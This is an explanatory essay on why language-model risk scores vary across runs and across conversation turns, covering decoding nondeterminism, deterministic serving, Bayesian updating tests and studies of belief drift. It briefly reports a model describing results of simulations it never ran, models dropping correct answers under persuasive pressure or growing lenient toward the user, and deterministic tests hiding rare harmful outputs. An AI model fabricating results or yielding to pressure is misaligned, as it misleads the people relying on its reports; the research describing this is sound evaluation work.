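In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They picked eight prompts on which the decision varied across 100 runs of the same prompt, with the model saying yes 46.3% of the time on average. For each candidate, they generated 500 reasoning traces, restarted each one from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences to see how each group changed the chance of a yes.

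Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified pushed the decision strongly towards no. Mentioning facts unrelated to the job, such as the candidate being bilingual, often made a no more likely too. The CV was the same on every run, so the decision depended partly on which facts the model happened to bring up. The researchers chose these prompts because the answers varied, so the results don't show how common such variation is.

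Small differences in emphasis can apparently add up over a long argument, so a single word need not decide the outcome. Macar and colleagues also gave another model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt with no hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

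*The Variance of Thought* (2026) states mathematically that if token choice is the only source of randomness, the variance of the final score equals the sum of the variances each choice is expected to add. A choice that commits the model to one argument may add a lot, while one that doesn't affect the score adds nothing.

Suppose the cloud agent's model is equally likely to follow either of the two arguments above, and that its scores average 0.64 after the first and 0.46 after the second. If *S* is the score and *R* is the reasoning before it, the law of total variance gives

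Var(*S*) = E[Var(*S* | *R*)] + Var(E[*S* | *R*])

The first term is the average variance of the score within one line of reasoning, and the second is the variance between the averages of different lines. Each average is 0.09 away from the overall mean of 0.55, so the second term is 0.09², or 0.0081. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, so their total variance is 0.0100, which leaves 0.0019 for the first term. In this example, 81% of the variance comes from which line of reasoning the model follows.

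*ODAR* (2026) uses the same formula, with a measure of how surprising the model's output is in place of a score, and assumes that the variance between lines of reasoning dominates in rigorous reasoning tasks. The evidence for that assumption is indirect. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, examined the probabilities that judge models gave to each possible score. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's scores had an average standard deviation of 0.103 when it gave a score immediately and 0.039 when it explained itself first, which suggests that the explanation mostly determines the score.

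Wang and colleagues generated one explanation per item at temperature 0, so their figures for judges that explain themselves cover only the variance in scores given that explanation. These figures don't show that reasoning makes scores steadier, because the remaining uncertainty may have moved into the choice of explanation.

Researchers can measure the split by holding one stage fixed and repeating the other. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) did this for a system in which one model call turned medical image data into text and a second call judged the text. Both stages were run 20 times, then the judging alone was repeated 10 times. The writing accounted for 61% of the variance and the judging for 39%. A similar experiment on risk scores would generate many lines of reasoning for each scenario and sample several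 scores after each one. Until someone does this, it is plausible but unproven that most of the variance in risk judgements comes from differences between lines of reasoning.

### Vague questions

The cloud agent's model has to estimate the chance of "serious loss". If the prompt doesn't say whether that includes an hour's downtime, or a deleted folder that someone can restore from a backup, the model may decide differently on each run. Similarly, GPT-4 invented new weights for the same chest-pain checklist in every session.

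A vague question can still produce fairly consistent answers, but the format of the question can change what those answers are. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the best music album ever, 50 times at each of three temperatures. When the prompt demanded a single album, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* on 90% of runs at temperature 0.8 and 82% at temperature 2. When the prompt didn't restrict the form of the answer, the model produced ranked lists that usually put that album third or fourth, with *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* most often at the top.

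Clear definitions help but may not be enough. In another experiment, the same researchers asked the model to classify a borrower who earned €60,000 a year, paid €24,000 a year towards debts and had missed no payments. The prompt defined medium risk as debt payments of 30% to 50% of income, so the right answer, at 40%, was medium. The researchers ran each of five versions of the question 100 times at every temperature. The share of correct answers depended strongly on the wording, and when the model was wrong, it classified the borrower as high risk. Telling it to review the ratio did not fix the errors, and some attempts at clearer wording made them more common.

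One version asked for the classification before the explanation. Some replies began with "High risk", then calculated the ratio as 40% and corrected themselves to medium. A program that read only the first line would have marked these replies wrong, even though the final answer was correct in every reply to this version. Some apparent instability can thus come from the software that extracts the judgement from the reply.

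### Changes of model version

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists silent provider updates among the causes of changed outputs. The usual precaution is to pin a version by requesting a snapshot with a date in its name, instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to another version.

Pinned versions eventually expire. OpenAI says it will shut down the snapshot gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 on 1 April 2027. After that, nobody will be able to reproduce a risk score from that model through OpenAI's service, even with the same settings. Some recent models also have no dated version to pin. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's default snapshot only as "gpt-6-astra", so users can't tell from the name whether the model has changed.

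Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest detecting such changes from the outside, by saving the distribution of answers to some test prompts and repeating them later. One way to compare the distributions is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the folder request once received scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on 10%, 30% and 60% of runs, and now receives them on 20%, 40% and 40%, the distance is 20 percentage points. Two sets of 100 runs from an unchanged model would typically differ by about 7 points by chance, so a distance of 20 would suggest that something had changed.

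### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

In theory, decoding at temperature 0, called greedy decoding, removes all randomness from sampling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

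All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and the other eight with "New York City". Both are correct, but the different wording changed the input for every later token.

Repeated runs can differ partly because computers round numbers. They store most numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,230 + 4 to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it calculates 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240.

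A language model performs many such sums for every token. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. When the batch is small, the server may split each long sum among several processor cores to keep them all busy, then add up the partial results. When the batch is large, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. The two methods group the same numbers differently, so the rounding differs. Two identical requests can therefore be calculated differently depending on how many other people are using the service at the time.

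The differences are usually tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two replies from Qwen3-8B diverged at the 280th step. The raw score of one token changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which put a competing token ahead.

In the case Qi and colleagues found, the server was processing only one request, so the batch did not cause the variation. A standard software component for the graphics processor gave slightly different results each time, and the variation disappeared when the researchers switched it off. Thinking Machines Lab identifies changes in batch size as the main reason hosted models vary, and says the calculations behind a reply normally repeat exactly if the batch is the same. This case is an exception, so controlling the batch alone may not be enough to make runs repeat.

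*M-GATE* (2026) notes that these differences tend to affect reasoning models most, because an early divergence can grow over a long chain of reasoning. A model that writes a thousand words before giving a risk score has many more chances to encounter a near-tie than one that gives the score immediately.

### How often does the answer change?

Repeated runs can differ in wording but reach the same judgement. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) gave three Claude 4.5 models programming tasks 50 times each at temperature 0, and got between 3 and 21 distinct replies per task. The differences were cosmetic, such as variable names or the wording of comments. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini's output at temperature 0 differed about a quarter of the time, compared with less than a tenth for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

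A model's answers and tool calls change less often than its wording. Qi and colleagues changed the other requests in a batch and found that the model's replies matched word for word only 52.6% of the time. In a separate set of 188 requests for an agent to call a software tool, changing the batch altered two of the calls. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that changing only the load on a server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

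These tasks have fairly clear right answers. Borderline risk judgements may change more often, because the model is more likely to give two scores nearly equal probability. This would fit the flipped refusals that Larsen found at temperature 0, though the judge probably caused some of those flips. If an agent takes thousands of actions a day and even 1% of the judgements change, approval of dozens of those actions would depend on how busy the server was.

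### Fixed seeds

A fixed seed makes the random number generator produce the same sequence each time, so a model can sample at a normal temperature and still give the same output. In the example at temperature 1, the program could give the score 0.4 for random numbers up to 0.10, 0.5 for numbers between 0.10 and 0.40, and 0.6 for anything higher. A random number of 0.25 would then always produce a score of 0.5.

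Fixing the seed works only if the probabilities also repeat. If rounding moves the boundary between scores of 0.5 and 0.6 from 0.4000 to 0.3998, a random number of 0.3999 gives 0.6 instead of 0.5, even with the same seed. One user's request can also get another's random numbers if the numbers depend on a request's position in the batch. According to Qi and colleagues, the CoRun system avoids this by tying the random-number generator to the request.

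*ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes that commercial services seldom guarantee that the same seed will produce the same output, and Joshi and colleagues report that OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" results for its seed setting. OpenAI also returns a system fingerprint, a code that helps users track changes to its systems. This code can help explain why a score changed, but users can't use it to restore the earlier score.

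### Deterministic serving and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab removed the remaining variation by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a graphics processor, so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

Making output deterministic slows generation. In the lab's own test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one improvement. *LLM-42* (2026) shows that one user's request for deterministic output can also slow down everyone else's requests. Adding one such request to a batch of ten ordinary ones cut the server's total output by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

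SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for running language models, now have deterministic modes. Xin and colleagues measured the slowdown from these modes in November 2026, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a smaller Qwen model. Each token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as normal in SGLang and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM, depending on the workload.

Newer methods add much less running time. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels already give the same result for any batch, and that results vary because the server chooses different kernels for different batches. Their system, Detent, fixes those choices in advance and takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal serving. *CoRun* (2026) and BlockLock instead keep the batch in a fixed shape by padding the unused space. One mode of BlockLock took only 0.5% to 0.8% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard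 machine-learning library.

Detent's guarantee holds only for one combination of hardware and software with its choices frozen, and BlockLock's also requires a fixed batch size. Moving to a different graphics processor can change the rounding again. The methods are also of little use to someone who rents a model through an online service because, according to *GYROval* (2026), such services do not guarantee deterministic output. Repeatable risk scores are therefore practical for organisations that run open models themselves, but mostly unavailable to customers of the leading closed models.

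### Which models still have a temperature setting?

Users of the strongest closed models often can't set the temperature to 0. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on. Users can switch reasoning off and set a temperature for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they have no temperature setting.

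Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* similarly tells developers to omit the temperature for both models, whose reasoning is always on. For the previous version of Fable, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* says the temperature must be 1.0 or unset.

Some services accept a temperature setting without applying it. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores any temperature sent to Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A researcher could set the temperature to 0, receive no error, and wrongly report that decoding was fixed.

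Temperature 0 still works on many other models. Garcia-Lorite and Merino used it with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 2026, and *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) lists Gemma 4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 among the models that apply it when used without a reasoning setting. Someone who needs temperature 0 may therefore have to use a weaker model or turn off its reasoning, and either could make the risk judgements worse.

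### What fixed decoding can't do

Perfect repeatability doesn't remove bias, and greedy decoding can add some. In the sampling example, temperature 0 always gives 0.60, although the average answer, weighted by the model's probabilities, is 0.55. If two lines of argument are about equally likely, greedy decoding follows the same one on every run, and the output shows no sign of the other.

*GYROval* cites Miller's warning that temperature 0 can make test results less precise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With one run per question, the variance of the results is 1/4. If answers are sampled, averaging many runs per question reduces the variance towards 1/12. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the variance stays at 1/4 however many runs are averaged. Temperature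 0 can also change the average score, which rises from 2/3 to 3/4 in one of Miller's examples.

Even with fixed decoding, rewording a prompt can change the answer, because the new wording changes the probabilities and so can change which answer is most likely. Joshi and colleagues found that models that looked perfectly reliable on a standard set of prompts had a substantial chance of failure when the prompts were paraphrased or reordered. A user who writes "remove the old folder" instead of "delete the old folder" could get a different score from the cloud agent's model, and get that same score every time they repeat the new wording.

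The main safety concern in *Stochastic CHAOS* is that fixed decoding hides rare harmful outputs. Suppose a chatbot responds to a certain message with dangerous instructions 2% of the time and a safe refusal the other 98%. A test with greedy decoding will probably produce only the refusal, giving a measured failure rate of zero. Once the chatbot is deployed with ordinary sampling, 10,000 such messages will produce about 200 dangerous replies. Joshi and colleagues found that tests with a single deterministic run systematically underestimated this kind of risk.

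Running the deployed chatbot at temperature 0 too would remove the mismatch between the test and actual use, but if an attacker found a wording that produced a harmful reply, it would work every time. Under sampling, the attacker may need several attempts, although Larsen's median of two suggests that this is little protection.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi and colleagues conclude that "deterministic inference kills", while Thinking Machines Lab regards unwanted variation as a bug that engineers should fix. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because repeatable arithmetic doesn't require greedy decoding. Xin and colleagues sampled with fixed seeds and reproduced every reply exactly across different batches. A tester could use 100 different seeds to see how often a harmful reply appears, then rerun any seed to investigate its reply. Joshi and colleagues' objection applies mainly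 to judging a model by its single most likely output.

Joshi and colleagues also distinguish exact repetition from the less strict goals of keeping the distribution of outputs the same across sets of runs and keeping the meaning the same when the wording varies. For a risk judgement, consistent meaning matters more than identical text. It doesn't matter to the user whether the model writes "Queens" or "New York City", as long as the agent doesn't delete the folder on one run and ask first on the next.

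### Reading the whole distribution

A program can calculate the mean of all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking one score token. In the example at temperature 1, the mean is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.55. This method requires no random pick and uses information that greedy decoding discards.

The mean is also much less sensitive to rounding. Suppose the scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have probabilities of 10.0%, 45.1% and 44.9%. Greedy decoding gives 0.5. If rounding swaps the last two probabilities, greedy decoding gives 0.6 and the agent stops to ask for confirmation, but the mean rises by only 0.0002. Rounding could still flip a decision based on the mean if the mean were almost exactly on the threshold, but this would be much rarer.

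Wang and colleagues found that the mean is also usually more accurate than the most likely score. Their judges compared pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one, and the mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons across models and tasks. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 9 without an explanation, using the mean raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

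Much of the mean's advantage comes from pairs in which GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both responses. These ties made up 17% of pairs, and the mean score was higher for the better response in 72% of them, so the model's score distribution contained useful information that the most likely score left out.

The gain was smaller on the benchmark's safety section, where GPT-4o's accuracy without explanations rose from 88.5% to 89.7%. With explanations, Llama's accuracy was lower using the mean score (73.0%) than the most likely score (76.2%). These tests measured how often the models picked the better of two responses. They don't show whether a risk score of 0.55 corresponds to a 55% chance of harm, and the mean will be biased if the model is.

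Written reasoning limits the benefit further, because once a model has argued for one conclusion, the score probabilities reflect only the uncertainty left within that line of reasoning. In the earlier split, reading the mean would remove the 0.0019 of variance within lines of reasoning but leave the 0.0081 between them, so the standard deviation would fall only from 0.10 to 0.09. Wang and colleagues found that when judges used the mean, those that gave only a score beat those that also wrote an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. Their judges were older models that wrote only brief explanations, so the result may not carry over to models trained to reason at length.

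OpenAI's instructions for GPT-6 also rule out requesting token probabilities under the same condition that rules out setting the temperature, so neither option is available for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The only way to see the spread of these models' scores is to run them repeatedly and pay for every run.

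## Why does the judgement move from turn to turn in one conversation?

A risk score should change during a conversation, because the user keeps supplying information. Probability theory sets a standard for how much it should change, and several recent studies have compared language models with that standard.

The standard is Bayes' rule, which as a formula is:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | serious loss) / P(evidence | no serious loss)

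In the earlier example, news of the nightly job raised the cloud agent's score for the folder request from 0.55 to 0.79. Suppose the user adds at the next turn that a full backup of the folder finished this morning. If this is a quarter as likely when deletion would cause serious loss as when it would not, the odds of serious loss fall from 3.67 to 0.92 and the score falls to 0.48. Both changes are correct, even though a score that moves from 0.55 to 0.79 to 0.48 looks erratic.

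If the user mentions the backup first, the score falls to 0.23 and then rises to 0.48. The order doesn't affect the final score as long as each fact's ratio doesn't depend on the other fact. A tester can therefore check for errors by presenting the same facts in both orders and looking for a consistent gap between the final scores.

### Why predictable drift is an error

Testers often don't know the right ratio for a message. The martingale property gives them a test that doesn't require it. If *p*ₜ is the score at turn *t* and *I*ₜ is all the information available by then, a rational scorer satisfies

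E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | *I*ₜ] = *p*ₜ

The expected next score equals the present score. Suppose the agent is about to search a log for an entry showing that the nightly job uses the folder. It has a 60% chance of finding one if deletion would cause serious loss, and a 20% chance if it wouldn't. With a present score of 0.55, the overall chance of finding an entry is 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.2, or 42%. Finding one would raise the score to 0.79, and finding none would lower it to 0.38. Weighted by their chances, these two scores average 0.55.

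The score will change, but nobody can predict whether it will rise or fall on average. If scores reliably fell by 0.05 over ten turns of small talk, either the early scores would be too high or the late ones too low.

The size of the movement also has a limit. If *p*(1 − *p*) measures the scorer's uncertainty, the expected squared change in the score should equal the expected fall in uncertainty. In the log example, both are 0.040. If a scorer's squared changes are consistently larger than its falls in uncertainty, its score is moving too much.

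The test has two limitations. Its expectation is an average over the mix of cases the scorer should expect, so if every test conversation ends in disaster, correct scores will rise in most of them. A scorer that always returns 0.55 also passes perfectly, as it would in a check of repeatability.

### Do language models pass?

An early study, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), tested models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple data, including coin flips. For coin flips, most models roughly satisfied the martingale property over short sequences but clearly violated it over longer ones.

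He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a simple regression:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × current belief + error

A rational scorer has a slope, β₁, of zero. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, a pattern He and colleagues call entrenchment. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. A separate judge model estimated the belief expressed at each step of the written reasoning.

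The slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups where a single model reasoned step by step. With a slope of 0.10, a belief of 0.8 rises by 0.06 more per step than a belief of 0.2. The slope averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Forecasts tended to be less accurate in set-ups where the slope was further from zero. These steps were all within one answer, so the results only suggest what might happen between turns.

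Newer models made the opposite error with new data. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments over ten rounds and saw the results after each round. All five overreacted, and their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds.

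The two findings are compatible because the models that He and colleagues tested were mostly reasoning without new evidence, while the other five received new results in every round. A risk scorer in a conversation both receives new messages and reasons about them, so it might overreact to a message and then become more extreme as it reasons. Neither experiment tested that combination.

### Noise can look like overreaction

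A score that happens to be too high at one turn will probably be lower at the next, even if the underlying judgement hasn't changed. Akke and colleagues showed that this makes a rational scorer look as if it overreacts. If the noise has variance σ² and the true scores have variance *V*, the expected slope for a rational scorer is

−σ² / (*V* + σ²)

If the noise in the cloud agent's scores has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, the slope is −0.01 / (0.09 + 0.01), or −0.10. That is about as large as the entrenchment He and colleagues measured for opinions, but in the opposite direction. They did not correct for noise, so the true entrenchment was probably stronger than they measured.

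Noise also adds 2σ² to the expected squared change at every turn, which inflates the result of the other test. In the example, this adds 0.02, half the justified movement from searching the log.

To correct the slope, Akke and colleagues use the score from one turn earlier as a stand-in for the current score. The earlier score's noise is unrelated to the noise in the change that follows, so the false correlation disappears. When they tested the method on a simulated rational agent with noisy scores, the ordinary slope was −0.035, wrongly indicating overreaction, and the corrected slope was 0.002. The real models still showed overreaction when measured with the corrected slope.

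### BayesBench

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tracked models' beliefs turn by turn in four environments.

| Environment | Evidence at each turn | What the model judges | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | One flip of a biased coin, 100 in total | Chance that the next flip is heads | Bayes' rule |
| Recommendations | One user's rating of a film, 50 in total | Which of four types the user is, and how they would rate another film | Bayes' rule |
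| Social judgement | Part of a Reddit post about a conflict | Whether the poster was in the wrong | The top-voted community verdict |
| Medical triage | One detail of a patient's symptoms | Urgency, on four levels | The label in the data set |

The tests covered seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. These models are old and mostly small by the standards of late 2026.

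At each turn, the researchers asked a multiple-choice question and read the probability the model gave to each option's letter. They repeated the question with the letters rotated, so that every answer appeared once under every letter, and averaged the results to cancel any preference for a particular letter. Because they read the probabilities instead of sampling an answer, random decoding added no noise to the measurement itself.

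In the coin task, the models had no initial information about the coin's bias, so the correct estimate is (1 + heads) / (2 + flips), which gives 0.75 after eight heads in ten flips. Most models' estimates moved in the right direction. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often went too far and gave probabilities near 0 or 1.

In the recommendation task, larger models were better at identifying the type of user but often worse at predicting the rating. Samanta and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the models' probabilities and the correct ones. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, this distance fell from 61 to 45 percentage points for user types but rose from 28 to 53 for ratings. Some gap was inevitable, because the models saw only average ratings for each type while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions. The result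 still matters for risk scoring, because a model can get better at recognising a situation without getting better at putting a number on it.

The same flips also produced different estimates when they came in one prompt and when they came turn by turn, especially in smaller models. Qwen 2.5 3B had the largest gap, so the researchers varied how many flips each message to it contained. Its average error was 0.26 with one flip per message, 0.15 with ten, and 0.18 with all 100 in a single message. They concluded that very short messages caused the problem, rather than the number of turns itself. Longer, self-contained messages did not show the effect.

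#### Taking part in the conversation

In the triage and social tasks, the model under test received the same facts in one of two ways. In the passive version, it read the facts one at a time with neutral acknowledgements in between. In the active version, another model played the patient or poster, and the model under test replied as an adviser.

Taking part in the conversation made the models' urgency ratings worse, even when the simulated patient described the symptoms accurately. For five of the seven models, the final probability they gave the correct urgency level fell by 0.054 to 0.173. The changes for the two largest models, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3 70B, were within the margin of error.

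In the social task, taking part made models less likely to blame the poster, particularly early on. They made more errors when the poster was at fault and fewer when the poster was not. For most models these changes nearly cancelled out, so the average error would hide the bias. An agent that becomes more lenient towards whoever it is talking to would make fewer unnecessary checks but miss more real dangers.

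In the active version, the simulated user reworded the facts and the model's own replies became part of the conversation, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. A version with the reworded messages but neutral acknowledgements in place of the model's replies would separate the two effects.

### Do newer models update correctly?

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found much better results with reasoning switched on. In its main test, the model had to identify a fictional protein from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt included the starting probabilities and exact rules for how likely each result was.

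Without reasoning, the five tested models put at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right protein than an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Three of the models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 families, also had a reasoning mode. With it on, their probabilities were almost exactly right, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

In a harder version, the calculation had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but, when it couldn't run code, reported results from simulations it had never run. With Python, it matched the ideal reasoner.

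The errors in BayesBench are therefore not a fixed limit of language models. But the protein task supplied every probability that Bayes' rule needs, while the cloud agent has to guess how likely a nightly job is to write to an important folder. If that guess is bad, the model's judgement can be wrong even when its arithmetic is perfect.

### Earlier answers become input

When a model scores a conversation that includes its earlier scores, it reads them as part of the evidence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, isolated this effect by having Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all its previous answers in its context. The model's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, although they should have stayed constant because the question never changed.

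Starting with five answers that the model had given independently in separate runs removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues suggest that a list of past answers gives the model a summary of its own uncertainty. The summary is unreliable with one or two answers and becomes informative with more. The model was small, and individual sequences of answers may still drift even when their average is steady.

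Seeing earlier answers can also make judgements more consistent. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 95% with critics and the same film scoring at least some lower figure. The second event can't be less likely than the first. When the questions came in separate chats, models broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios in almost every test. When all the questions came in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30.

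If a risk scorer rates each turn in a fresh chat, one bad score can't influence the next, but the scores may be inconsistent with each other. Keeping earlier scores in view makes them more coherent, but an early mistake can persist. In BayesBench, Llama 3B responded to one poster's apology by assuring them that they had done nothing wrong, although the evidence indicated that they had. That reassurance stayed in the conversation for every later judgement.

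### Pressure from the user

A user who writes "nobody has used that folder for months" has supplied some evidence. Suppose a user is half as likely to write this when deletion would cause serious loss as when it would not. The cloud agent's score should then fall from 0.55 to 0.38. If the user repeats the claim three more times without adding anything, the score should stay at 0.38. A model that treats each repetition as new evidence will end up at 0.07.

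In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested how models respond to up to four persuasive messages in favour of a wrong answer. They used 1,236 yes/no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, all of which GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence. The messages relied on repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each message, they checked the model's answer with a separate question that they kept out of the conversation, because a model can reject an argument in its reply and still change its answer.

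With the basic messages, the six models abandoned a correct answer on an average of 82% of medical questions and about 57% of general-knowledge questions. GPT-4o mini, the most resistant model overall, still did so on 57% of the medical questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, 82.5% of the changes came after the first persuasive message.

Larger models were not reliably more resistant, as Qwen 2.5 7B resisted better on average than the 72B version. Models changed their answers sooner when asked to state their confidence. All six models are older or small, so these rates probably overstate how easily a current leading model would change its answer. The messages also contained false claims and invented statistics, which a model with no other source of information might reasonably give some weight.

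Two beliefs can be equally strong at first and differ in how easily they change. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway. The belief about Oslo is more fragile because the model also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden.

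They measured this fragility in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For each belief, they took the other statements the model did not reject, had the model assume each was true, and calculated the share that left the belief's probability above a threshold. They estimated the probabilities from the model's internal activity instead of its written answers. Among equally strong beliefs, the less stable ones moved more on average under repeated challenge in 83.3% of model-subject combinations. A score of 0.55 may therefore indicate little about how far a persistent user could push it.

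### Commitments that exist only in the model

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested whether models, like people, can remember a secret choice while answering questions about it. A model received a list of ten numbers or ten things, secretly picked one, and answered another model's yes/no questions about it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had picked, so the original conversation continued without that question.

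Nearly every conversation included at least one change of target. GPT-4o's target changed at 43% of turns when it was a number and 23% when it was a thing, even though the judge found no contradictions in its answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's target changed at every turn when it was a number, but at 12% of turns when it was a thing. Randomness in decoding can't explain most of this, because the temperature was 0 wherever the model allowed it.

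The target probably changes because the model never stored a choice. At each turn it works out a target from the text so far, and several items may fit all the earlier answers. The same could happen to a risk judgement the model forms but never writes down, such as a decision to treat a user's account as suspicious. The targets held steady when the researchers put the choice into the conversation, which is one argument for keeping a written belief state outside the model.

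Luo and colleagues made Qwen 2.5 14B's judgement more stable by training it to keep its probabilities close to those at the first check. It then changed its judgement on 14% of turns, down from 37%. In the same study, reasoning reduced changes for some models and tasks and increased them for others. All of these models are several generations old.

### Rules that the model can repeat but doesn't follow

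A risk score can also move because the model stops applying the definition it is based on. Suppose the cloud agent's instructions define any outage longer than an hour as serious loss. Ten turns later, the model might still be able to repeat that rule but score a three-hour outage as harmless.

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) introduces StateTrack-Bench, a test for this kind of failure. A user sets a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asks related questions that make the rule awkward to follow. At turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, the researchers split the conversation into two copies. The model answers the next question in one copy and restates the rule in the other.

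They tested seven models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The share of answers that both followed the rule and completed the immediate task ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In 88.6% of failures, the model could still state the rule correctly. A longer memory would not fix those failures, because the model already had the information.

The results give little evidence that models generally get worse as conversations get longer. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, with no steady decline in between. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped 10 points, which accounts for most of the decline. It also produced 47 of the roughly 80 failures among the 875 answers, so the other six models had only about 33 failures between them, too few to show much about each one. Models failed to apply logical rules, such as following a policy only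 when a condition holds, more often than they failed to remember facts. A definition of serious loss is closer to a logical rule than to a remembered fact.

### How to separate noise from movement

A tester can check whether a score has really moved by freezing the conversation at each turn and scoring it several times. The spread of scores at one turn measures run-to-run variation, and the differences between the average scores at different turns measure movement. Each scoring run should use a separate copy of the conversation, as in the studies of persuasion, secret targets and lasting rules, so that asking for a score doesn't affect later turns.

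Suppose the user sends the cloud agent three messages that contain no relevant information. The tester scores the conversation ten times before the first message and ten times after each one. The averages are 0.56, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.43, and the standard deviation at every turn is 0.10. Noise alone would give the averages a variance of about 0.10² / 10, or 0.0010. Their actual variance is 0.0032. The difference is an estimate of the variance due to movement:

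movement variance ≈ variance of the turn averages − (variance within turns / runs per turn)

This gives a variance of 0.0022, or a standard deviation of about 0.05. The fall of 0.13 from the first turn to the last is nearly three times its standard error of 0.045, so it is probably real. Detecting smaller drifts takes many more runs. The tester would need 32 runs at each turn for a change of 0.05 to be twice its standard error.

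Holding the text fixed also fixes the model's earlier replies. In another run of the conversation, the model might have reassured the user less and ended with a higher score. Measuring this effect requires running the whole conversation several times with the same user messages and scoring each turn of each run repeatedly. If scores at the same turn differ between runs by more than scoring noise explains, the excess shows how much the score depends on the model's own replies.

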